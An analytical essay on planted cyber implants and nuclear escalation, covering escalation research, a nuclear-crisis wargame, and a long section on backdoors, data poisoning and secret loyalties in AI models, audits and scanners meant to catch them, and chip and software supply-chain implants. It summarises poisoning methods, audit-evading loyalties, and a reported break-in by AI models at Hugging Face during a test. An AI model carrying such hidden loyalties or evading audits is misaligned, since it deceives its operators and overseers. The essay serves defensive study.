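No known war began because of a compromise planted in advance. Israel's exploding pagers may come closest, but Israel and Hezbollah were already fighting. Several scholars think this record reflects a lasting feature of cyber operations.

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that a government that wants to retaliate through a network may lack suitable access when it needs it, because gaining access takes months or years. Even with access, it can't be sure what the attack will do, and the damage is often limited and temporary. If it attacks, it may also lose a source of intelligence or a tool it wanted to save. It could use bombs or missiles instead, but Borghard and Lonergan expect governments to do that only in rare circumstances.

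Valeriano and Jensen's data support this. They count 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruptions such as flooding a website with traffic, and 35 were attempts to degrade or destroy something. Only about a third led to a cyber response within a year, and about 60% of those responses were low-level, such as defacing websites. Most of the rest were American counterstrikes against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Victims rarely responded with anything more severe than the original operation.

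Cyber operations may even help to prevent violence. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites. Valeriano and Jensen see this as a way for Russia to respond without using missiles. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* summarises the wider argument that cyber operations encourage restraint: they give rivals more room to bargain, they provoke less emotion than violence does, and civilian and military networks depend on each other too much for anyone to attack them lightly.

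The sceptics' doubts also apply to nuclear implants. If the effects of cyber operations are as uncertain as Borghard and Lonergan think, a sensible attacker would rarely have the 95% confidence it needed in the earlier example to fight a target that was certain to stand firm. North Korea's progress after years of reported sabotage should make an attacker even less confident.

### How much the peaceful record can tell

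The record is more reassuring about some dangers than others. Two of the cases above were aimed at nuclear weapons or their command systems, and neither has good public evidence behind it:

| Case | Aimed at nuclear forces? | Could disable something? | Used? | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | No | No | Yes, for spying | Internal CIA history and Swiss inquiry |
| Canopy Wing | Yes | Yes | No | East German intelligence |
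| Stuxnet | No, a uranium plant | Yes | Yes | The code, with unnamed officials on who made it |
| Nitro Zeus | No | Yes | No | Unnamed officials |
| North Korean launches | Yes, missile tests | Yes | Reportedly | Unnamed officials |
| Volt Typhoon | No known case | Potentially | Not for known sabotage | Agency findings and court filings |

A rough calculation shows how little can be learned from so few nuclear cases. If each of the 35 degrading operations had carried an 8% chance of starting a war, there would be only about a 5% chance of getting through all of them without one. The risk from an average operation of that kind was therefore probably lower than 8%. With two operations against nuclear forces, even a 75% risk from each would leave about a 6% chance of no war. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but two peaceful cases can't rule it out. (The calculation treats the operations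 as independent and equally risky, which they certainly weren't.)

Secrecy makes the sample less representative, because the implants most likely to become known are the ones that someone has used, found or leaked. Valeriano and Jensen acknowledge that there are surely countless operations unknown to outsiders. If twenty implants existed in nuclear forces around the world, and each independently had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 12% chance that none had.

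Valeriano and Jensen record how states responded to operations against them, so their findings bear mainly on whether a target that discovers an implant will escalate. On that question, they support Gartzke and Lindsay's view that the consequences of discovery are relatively mild. A dataset of cyber operations would miss a war that began because the target never found the implant, and historians might attribute that war to the original dispute unless the attacker's secret files became public.

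Even the sceptics think that government policy could end this restraint. Valeriano and Jensen wrote their study to oppose a more aggressive American strategy of entering rivals' networks to stop attacks before they began. They feared the strategy would make escalation more likely by changing the habits that had kept earlier operations limited.

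## What wargames show about players who hold or fear an implant

Known operations against nuclear forces are too few to show how a government would act in a crisis if it had an implant in its rival's command system or knew of one in its own. A wargame can put people in that position, though without real stakes. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results of such a game, played by 580 people in 115 teams.

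They used it to compare three predictions from earlier research. The first was that a state that fears for its command system will use nuclear weapons first, or loosen its control over them so that it can still retaliate. The second was that the same fear will make that state more cautious. The third was that the danger comes from the other state, which will target its rival's nuclear forces if it trusts its own means of attack.

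### Two equal states and four conditions

Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of "Our State", with roles such as head of state and defence minister. Its neighbour, "Other State", was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons. The two states disputed the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people shared Other State's ethnicity. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising there, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered being the first to use them.

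Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: having an exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither. An exploit gave the team a way to attack Other State's NC3, and a vulnerability gave Other State a way to attack the team's NC3. The exploit was in effect an implant, since the team already had access and only had to decide whether to use it.

Teams with the exploit learned that it was highly likely to work and would stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. It was relatively covert, though others might eventually trace it, and nobody knew how long the access would last. Teams with the vulnerability read almost the same description of Other State's exploit, and learned that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. The researchers told the remaining teams that they had no access to Other State's system, or no vulnerability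 in their own.

For each scenario, the team wrote a response plan and chose from a list of sixteen actions. Each player then answered a survey about their reasons. Playing both scenarios took about three hours. Nobody played Other State, and a team's choices in the first scenario did not affect the second.

### What the teams did

Most teams were cautious in the first, milder crisis. They relied on diplomacy and sanctions, mobilised troops without attacking, and hoped to restore the status quo. No team used nuclear weapons. In the severe crisis, 85% of teams launched air attacks, but only 37% invaded Other State in return and 9% used nuclear weapons.

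| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert, milder crisis | Planned a cyberattack on Other State's NC3, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, counted together with the row below | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%, counted together with the row above | 0% |

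In the severe crisis, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

The percentages for nuclear use represent very few teams. About 20 of the 115 teams played only the milder scenario, so 9% of the rest is eight or nine teams. *Appendix A*, the article's online supplement, lists nuclear use by location, including one of two teams at Harvard, one of five in Norway and one of eleven at Sandia National Laboratories.

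All eight or nine teams had an exploit. If half the teams in the game had one and it made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 250 or less, so the exploit probably mattered. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence. It is five or six teams against three, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The difference in nuclear alerts in the milder crisis is also uncertain. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly 23 teams with an exploit and 16 without one went on alert, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

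### Why teams used the exploit

Among exploit-only teams, use of the exploit rose from 45% in the milder crisis to 82% in the severe one. Many that held back at first said they were reserving it for later. This fits Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, which predicts more use when the stakes are higher. But 45% is high for a crisis that most teams hoped to settle by diplomacy. The players didn't know how long the access would last, which in the model is a reason to use it early. They also lost nothing by using it early, because they could use it again in the second scenario.

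Teams that also had a vulnerability used their exploit about half as often in the milder crisis, and some of their players said they held back because of the vulnerability. One such team left Other State's command system alone to avoid unintended effects. This restraint had disappeared by the severe crisis, when 92% of these teams attacked.

The most common reason players gave for using the exploit was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the severe crisis, 43 teams explicitly described counterforce in their plans:

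- 20 described only the cyberattack on Other State's command system.
- 19 combined the cyberattack with other attacks on its nuclear forces, such as air strikes.
- 4 planned other attacks without the cyberattack, and none of these had an exploit.

The total overstates the exploit's effect because using the exploit itself counted as counterforce. The 19 combined plans are better evidence that it encouraged other kinds of attack. One exploit-only team planned to attack the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake its territory and force Other State to surrender. Gartzke and Lindsay had doubted that any state would plan to disable a rival's command system without also striking the weapons. In the game, about half the plans that included the cyberattack mentioned nothing else, though short written plans may leave things out.

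Many players thought that a cyberattack was less escalatory than the alternatives, partly because it was covert. Some also wanted the attack to impress Other State. One team hoped to keep its attack "undercover" while showing that it could defend itself, though it is hard to do both. Another planned to carry out the cyberattack and then give Other State three hours to withdraw or face a nuclear attack. This plan is close to Gartzke and Lindsay's advice to back up a cyber threat with visible ones.

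### Were the players overconfident?

Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence in the exploit. But the researchers had told the teams it would probably work, so using it isn't enough to show overconfidence.

The teams without an exploit are more revealing. Just over 30% of them planned such an attack in the severe crisis anyway, and many of those made it central to their strategy. Their handouts had told them they had no access, and nothing in the briefing described what a cyberattack on nuclear forces could do. They must have supplied their own ideas about how well it would work. (If the list of sixteen actions included an attack on NC3, some teams may have just ticked it without thinking much about whether they could do it.)

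Players with the exploit and players with the vulnerability also reacted differently, although they received nearly identical descriptions. Those with the exploit tended to trust it. Many teams with the vulnerability planned to patch it or demonstrate that their system could cope, even though nobody had told them where the weakness was. The researchers had not expected this difference.

If real governments behave like these players, attackers may accept worse odds than they should according to the bargaining models. In an earlier example, an attacker facing a target that was certain to stand firm needed to be 95% sure that its implant would work. The players were told only that the exploit had a "high probability of success", and most of them attacked. However, they had no reason to think that Other State was certain to stand firm, and they would not lose real cities if the exploit failed.

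### What the vulnerability did

None of the vulnerability-only teams used nuclear weapons, although they should have been the most likely to do so if fear caused pre-emption. No plan from any team gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for nuclear use. In the surveys, 60% of players on vulnerability-only teams said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons in the milder crisis, and 48% in the severe one. Several said they doubted their own weapons would work.

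This counts against the prediction that a state will fire its missiles because it fears losing them, but it doesn't rule out the danger, because only about 24 vulnerability-only teams played the severe scenario. Even if each team had a 10% chance of using nuclear weapons, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them would.

The result also gives some support to Gartzke and Lindsay's view that bad news about its forces can make a target more cautious. But the players' caution was limited to nuclear weapons. About half of all teams knew of a vulnerability, yet few teams of any kind were willing to surrender the Gray Region. In the earlier Chicken example, a target that suspected even a 1 in 30 chance of an implant should have backed down. Resisting made more sense in the game because the teams could fight on with conventional forces and giving in meant losing part of their own country.

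Some teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability pre-emptively attacked Other State's command system because they were worried about their own. One wrote that it had to assume its system was compromised, so it would use the cyberattack to buy time and prevent a nuclear attack. These teams were under use-or-lose pressure, but they used the exploit instead of their missiles. Their written reasons are stronger evidence that fear encouraged these attacks than the difference between 92% and 82%, which is only two or three teams.

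Other teams planned to predelegate launch authority to lower commanders, or to automate the launch, so that they could retaliate even if Other State cut off their leaders. In the milder crisis, one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability authorised lower-level commanders to launch nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State. A vulnerability-only team went further in the severe crisis. It planned to announce that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, could launch on their own authority if Other State used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

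The teams hoped that such threats would make Other State less confident in its exploit. The threats might work on a rival that hears and believes them. But a rival that doesn't believe them might use its exploit to prevent retaliation and end up triggering it. Schneider and colleagues regard predelegation and automation as the main dangers on the vulnerable side, because of the risk of an accidental launch.

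### What the game leaves untested

The game was one-sided, so no team saw how Other State responded. The researchers chose this design so they could repeat the game under the same conditions and compare the results, and they note that many plans contained "if they do this, we will do that" steps. But no team with an exploit ever learned that its attack had failed, or that the other side had delegated its launch authority. The game therefore measured what teams were prepared to do, not how often their crises would have ended in war.

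This makes it hard to compare the results with those of game theory. Soper found that a one-sided cyber advantage is stabilising when both players know about it, presumably because the weaker one gives way. The exploit-only teams' rate of nuclear use, the highest of any group, doesn't clearly contradict this finding, because nobody played a weaker Other State that could have given way first.

Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit unusually powerful on purpose, because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely affect how states behave. If even this exploit had changed nothing, they could have concluded that weaker ones wouldn't matter either. But it did change what teams planned, so the game doesn't show whether a less reliable exploit would have the same effect. They think a real exploit this powerful is unlikely unless a state has built a highly centralised command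 system with very few backups. They recommend less centralised command networks to make attackers doubt their exploits, but they didn't describe the exploit as doubtful to any team in the game.

The game's biggest gap as a test of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is that no team had a vulnerability it didn't know about. They consider a target most dangerous when it trusts missiles that will not launch, but every vulnerable team in the game had read a warning about its command system. The closest substitute is a team with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability, which believed its forces were sound, as an unaware target would. These teams were as likely as the vulnerability-only teams to go on nuclear alert in the milder crisis and more likely to do so in the severe one. This is weak evidence that ignorance makes a target bolder, and it doesn't show what would happen if such a team then faced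 a confident attacker.

The two states were also equal in everything but the cyber conditions, unlike the pairs that worry Gartzke and Lindsay most. When asked how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans, at least 40% of players said they would have done more in cyberspace in either case.

Most players were unlike the people who would make these decisions. Just over half were senior professionals, but only 16% called themselves nuclear experts and 15% cyber experts, and 71% were American. Behaviour varied a lot between locations. In the milder crisis, none of the seven teams at Tufts University went on nuclear alert, compared with seven of the twelve in Argentina. Playing in groups probably made the results more realistic, because real leaders have advisers who can object. One player reported that teammates had "overruled and impeached" a head of state who wanted to use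 nuclear weapons.

Two studies put language models into simulated nuclear crises, but neither describes giving any player a hidden exploit. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 crises against live opponents. His closest equivalent to a hidden exploit is an accident that makes a player's move more aggressive than intended, because only that player knows it was an accident. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions with no opponent, including one about an open conventional attack that had halved a state's nuclear capacity. Their models chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation, whereas Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of his games. The first figure counts answers and the second counts games, but a gap that wide suggests the results depend heavily on how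 researchers set up the exercise.

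## Implants in an AI model's weights and training data

An AI model that sorts intelligence reports or steers a drone is part of a state's forces, so a rival has a reason to hide an implant in it. The implant can be hard to find because the model's behaviour comes from its weights rather than from written instructions. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that developers adjust during training until the model's outputs fit the training examples. An inspector could read every weight and still not know how the model will respond to an untested input.

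Training a language model usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using a huge collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, it learns to behave as an assistant or do a particular job from a smaller set of chosen examples. An attacker can interfere with either stage or alter the finished weights.

### How hidden behaviour gets in

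Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe four routes.

- Poisoned pre-training data: the attacker puts documents on the public web and hopes that the developer collects them. This requires no inside access, but the attacker can't control whether the documents get past the developer's filters or have the effect it wants.
- Poisoned fine-tuning data: the attacker usually needs an insider, because most of this data is private. The insider may be able to study the filters and shape the data to pass them.
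- Altered weights: the attacker changes the numbers in the model directly. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about this route because it leaves clear traces, but their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. More careful edits might not be so obvious.
- A swapped model: the attacker trains a compromised model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one.

At least one person has apparently put an implant in an AI model through the public web. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safety rules.

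Ordinary performance tests would probably reveal an attack that made a rival's model worse at everything. A backdoor is harder to notice because it affects the model only when a chosen trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage the target. A compromised model could also underestimate the attacker's strength in intelligence reports, add subtle flaws to the software it writes, or leak secrets. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored AI agents whose triggers worked more than 94% of the time, while their scores on ordinary tasks fell by less than 1%.

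The trigger may be easier to deliver to a drone than to a missile. A model normally takes in pictures and text from outside, so the attacker might paint the trigger on a vehicle or put it in a message they expect the target to intercept.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier research on pre-training assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

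The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

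The same pattern appeared in two other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed pre-training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the second attack.

These results suggest that larger models are easier to poison than people had thought, since the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents and has more data to hide them in. But producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex ones need more documents. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) gives some evidence that they do, at least in fine-tuning. A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed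 response worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. A behaviour that depended on the meaning of a conversation needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations and still appeared only about 70% of the time.

A developer can try to filter out poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger asked a language model to rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated conversations was. Poisoned data is much more diluted in web-scale training sets. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest models in the 2025 study would have read about 155 million of them. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would then produce about 155,000 false alarms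 and find at most 250 poisoned documents.

Some poisoned data doesn't look suspicious. Lamerton and Roger cite *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues, which found that language models can pass behavioural traits to one another through innocuous-seeming data. Banerjee and Aarne describe two later results. In one, a language model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what the hidden behaviour looked like. In the other, a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

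### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a disposition to serve someone else, and is broader than the backdoors described so far, which link a particular trigger to a particular action. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model.

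Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies secretly loyal models by how widely the loyalty is active and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects. At the other extreme, a model would continually judge its situation and find its own ways to help the principal it is loyal to.

A broad loyalty would be very attractive to an attacker planning for a distant crisis. To plant a narrow backdoor, the attacker has to decide years ahead what will trigger it and what the model should then do. A broadly loyal model could work out for itself that a crisis had begun and which failure would help its principal most. But a loyalty that is always active gives the target more chances to notice it.

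*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes secret loyalties that need a password to activate them from those that don't. An insider could introduce the password after deployment, and copies of the model that saw it might pass it on to others. Forethought is mainly concerned that a loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty. It believes these attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Banerjee and Aarne also think current models lack the capabilities needed to scheme on someone's behalf.

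Experiments so far have produced something closer to a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour a particular politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would benefit the politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the relevant views, and in at most 1% where the politician was someone else. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty. The result shows that a hidden behaviour can depend on what a conversation means instead of on a fixed phrase, but it does not show that a model can pursue someone's interests over months and in unfamiliar situations.

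Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This resembles a loyalty, but nobody can tell from the behaviour alone whether it was put there on purpose.

### What cryptography can hide

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) are undetectable.

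Their first result uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An attacker can modify any classifier so that it changes its answer when the input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual, so finding the backdoor this way is as hard as breaking the signature scheme. A tester who can look inside the model, however, might notice the part that checks signatures.

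The second result covers such a tester, but for a much smaller class of models. These models first transform each input using a set of random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes afterwards. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers. Even someone with the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the tampered model from an untampered one.

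Both proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. The second proof doesn't apply directly to today's large language models, because developers train them differently. But it does show that access to a model's weights isn't always enough to find a backdoor.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker limited to poisoning data can't get the same protection. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker trains a model on $m$ examples labelled with $V$. Suppose also that the finished backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and misfires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others. Watching whether the backdoor fires then tells an observer the value of $V$, with an error rate of at most

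$$\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

Training the backdoor therefore produces a working trigger detector. A defender with $m$ labelled examples of its own could run the same training and expect a detector about as good. So an attacker cannot use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule behind the trigger was easy to learn, but neither was better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

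The theorem does not cover altered weights, tampered random numbers or optimised poisoned inputs. It also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which Kaneko expects to come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. An implant that stays dormant until a crisis causes no incidents before then, so the defender may have no such examples until the attacker has used it.

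### Searching a model for an implant

In January 2024, Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper made backdoors in language models seem very hard to deal with. The researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger was present, then tried to remove the behaviour. Standard safety training didn't remove it, and training the models on deliberately difficult inputs made it harder to detect (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026).

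Researchers have since had more success when they could look inside the model. Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, used simple detectors that read the model's internal activity to tell when it was about to misbehave. Given a random triggered input and a random ordinary one, the detectors rated the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the more complex trigger in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two existing detectors performed close to guessing, while the paper's own method remained almost perfect.

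Both methods detect a trigger when it arrives. The target could then block an attack in progress, but wouldn't learn in peacetime that the model contains an implant. The attacker might also have compromised the detector. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a study in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier meant to catch harmful content.

Other experiments have tested whether people can find a hidden behaviour in advance. In a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, some teams trained models with hidden objectives, and other teams with varying levels of access to the models tried to discover those objectives. Lamerton and Roger report that tools for interpreting a model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

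Lamerton and Roger then audited their own models without looking inside them. They tried five methods of exposing the loyalty, such as questioning the model or writing the start of its answer, and collected 30 responses for each combination of model, method and level of auditor knowledge. None of the methods found the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. Knowing the politician raised the success rate to at most 17%. Forethought had written in January that audits of this type could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models, so the narrow kind seems to be an exception.

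A target worried about a rival state would at least have an obvious principal to test for. It would still have to guess what activates the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger warn that trying every plausible combination would take too much computing power.

Several groups have tried to automate the search. A scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, which often makes the model repeat those examples, and picks out phrases that recur. It then tests these phrases for effects typical of a trigger, such as the model processing the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt or giving much less varied answers. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

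*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead looks for unusual changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) works without the weights, by feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. The Microsoft figures below come from AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026).

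| Method | Needs the weights? | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after a correction | Yes | Every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects | 0 of 6 clean models |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | No | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts | 2 in 1,185 attempts on clean models |
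| Lamerton and Roger, principal unknown | No | 0% | 0% |

The true false-alarm rates could be higher than the reported figures, because the researchers tested so few clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. Before it was corrected, the scan of fine-tuned weights wrongly flagged two of the six clean models only because their developers had trained them at a slower rate. A government may not know exactly how its supplier trained a model, and a false alarm about a rival's implant can be dangerous in itself.

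The scanners also work best on simple backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its method has more trouble when the trigger leads to varied responses, and may miss some types of backdoor altogether. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series, not a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The paper's own method made that text stand out, but it pointed only to the general subject of the trigger.

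Researchers planted all the backdoors in these tests themselves. A hostile state could first test its implants against every published scanner, then plant only one that none of them detected. Forethought therefore suggests that AI companies might have to keep some details of their audits secret.

### Survival and reliability

The target's own training may remove an implant from its model. Sleeper Agents suggests that a backdoor can survive safety training, but its researchers didn't plant their backdoors during pre-training. When Souly and colleagues continued to pre-train their language-switching models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened, at rates that depended on how the team had arranged the poisoned data. The team didn't test whether any of their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

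Forethought lists as an open problem whether a developer could remove a password it doesn't know. The developer might, for instance, plant ten other passwords and train the model to ignore them, hoping that the model would then ignore the unknown one too.

Militaries may also replace their models often. In a hypothetical case with six-monthly updates, an implant with an 80% chance of surviving each update would have only about a 26% chance of still working after three years. A new model trained from scratch would not inherit an implant from the old weights, though its training data might include the same poisoned documents from the web. Frequent replacement gives the attacker a reason to use its implant early, as in Axelrod and Iliev's timing model.

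Even an implant that survives might fall short of the roughly 95% reliability that the attacker in the earlier example needed against a determined target. Backdoors with a fixed trigger can be that reliable in the laboratory, but the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger implanted was active in only about 70% of conversations similar to those the model had learned from. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating condition triggered the loyalty between 40% and 50% of the time, and almost never in models trained on more diluted poison. A real crisis would probably differ from the training examples even more than the auditor's conversations did.

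Backdoors can also go off by accident. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor still misfired on about 1% of ordinary inputs at the end of training. At that rate, a model handling 10,000 requests a day would misbehave about 100 times daily, and somebody would probably investigate. An implant in a missile can sit untouched for years, but a model in daily use constantly receives inputs that might expose a badly made backdoor.

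The attacker would have trouble checking whether its implant works. If the target's military model is based on a public one, the attacker can test its trigger on the public version, but not on the version the target has since retrained in secret.

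## Implants in chips, firmware and software suppliers

An AI model with clean weights still depends on chips, the other machines in its data center, and software written by thousands of outside developers. An attacker that can't access the model can put an implant in any of these. Whether the attacker has to keep the implant secret depends partly on how long the target would take to remove it.

### From chip design to model download

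The removal times below are rough guesses for a large data centre whose owner already knows what is wrong.

| Part | Who could plant an implant | What it could do | How the target might find it | Time to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Designer, supplier of part of the design, manufacturer | Stop the chip, corrupt results, leak secret keys | Taking chips apart, odd behaviour in use | Months to years |
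| Firmware | Device maker, thief of its signing key, someone handling a shipment | Keep a machine from starting, spy on everything above it | Comparing it with a trusted copy | Days to weeks |
| Power, cooling and network equipment | Equipment maker, installer, maintenance contractor | Shut down a whole hall of machines | Watching for unexpected connections | Hours to disconnect, months to replace |
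| Software package | Its maintainer, or someone who has taken over the maintainer's account | Steal data, let in other code | Automatic scanners, reading the code | Hours |
| Downloaded model | Uploader, intruder at the download site | Whatever a backdoor in the weights can do | Checking the file, testing the model | Hours for a swapped file, weeks if the model needs retraining |

Testing is a poor way to find an implant in a chip. If a hidden circuit switches on only when the chip processes one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. An inspector can instead strip a chip down and photograph its circuits layer by layer, but this destroys the chip, and the buyer usually has no copy of the design to compare the photographs with.

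The number of chips the inspector has to destroy depends on where the attacker got in. If someone altered the design, every chip has the flaw, so one is enough. If someone swapped 1% of the chips in a shipment, the inspector would have to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching one.

Replacing the chips is slow because makers can't supply enough of them. According to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), Chinese firms had ordered about two million of Nvidia's H200 chips for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock.

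Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. Wiping a server's disks and reinstalling everything on them leaves the firmware in place. Makers can normally send out new firmware over the network, but a target that no longer trusts the update system has to replace the firmware by hand. If each server takes half an hour, 50 technicians working eight-hour days would need twelve and a half working days to finish 10,000 servers, about as long as the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis.

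An attacker can also interfere with the power and cooling equipment that computers depend on. AI servers overheat quickly without cooling. Operators can often disconnect the remote controls and run the equipment manually, so the interruption would be short unless the attack damaged something slow to replace, such as a large transformer.

Hackers have put implants in commercial software updates and in packages, the ready-made code that developers build into their own programs. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian foreign intelligence hid code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed those updates, and the code went unnoticed for months. In 2024, an engineer investigating slow logins found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many versions of Linux include. The person who planted the backdoor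 had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's maintainer, but the engineer found it within weeks of its release.

Users can quickly replace a compromised software package once they know about it, but finding out what the attacker did while it was installed may take much longer. An intruder who used the package to steal passwords no longer needs it to get in.

Many developers download finished models instead of training their own. A model's creator can publish a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, so that users can tell if someone has swapped the file. The fingerprint doesn't help if the original file was already compromised. Download sites are also targets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, during a test of their hacking abilities.

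### When a flaw outlasts the crisis

Suppose a target has 100,000 altered chips and can replace 2,000 a week. Replacing them all takes 50 weeks. If $T$ is the total replacement time and $t$ is the time since the target learned of the flaw, the share of altered chips still in place is

$$1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

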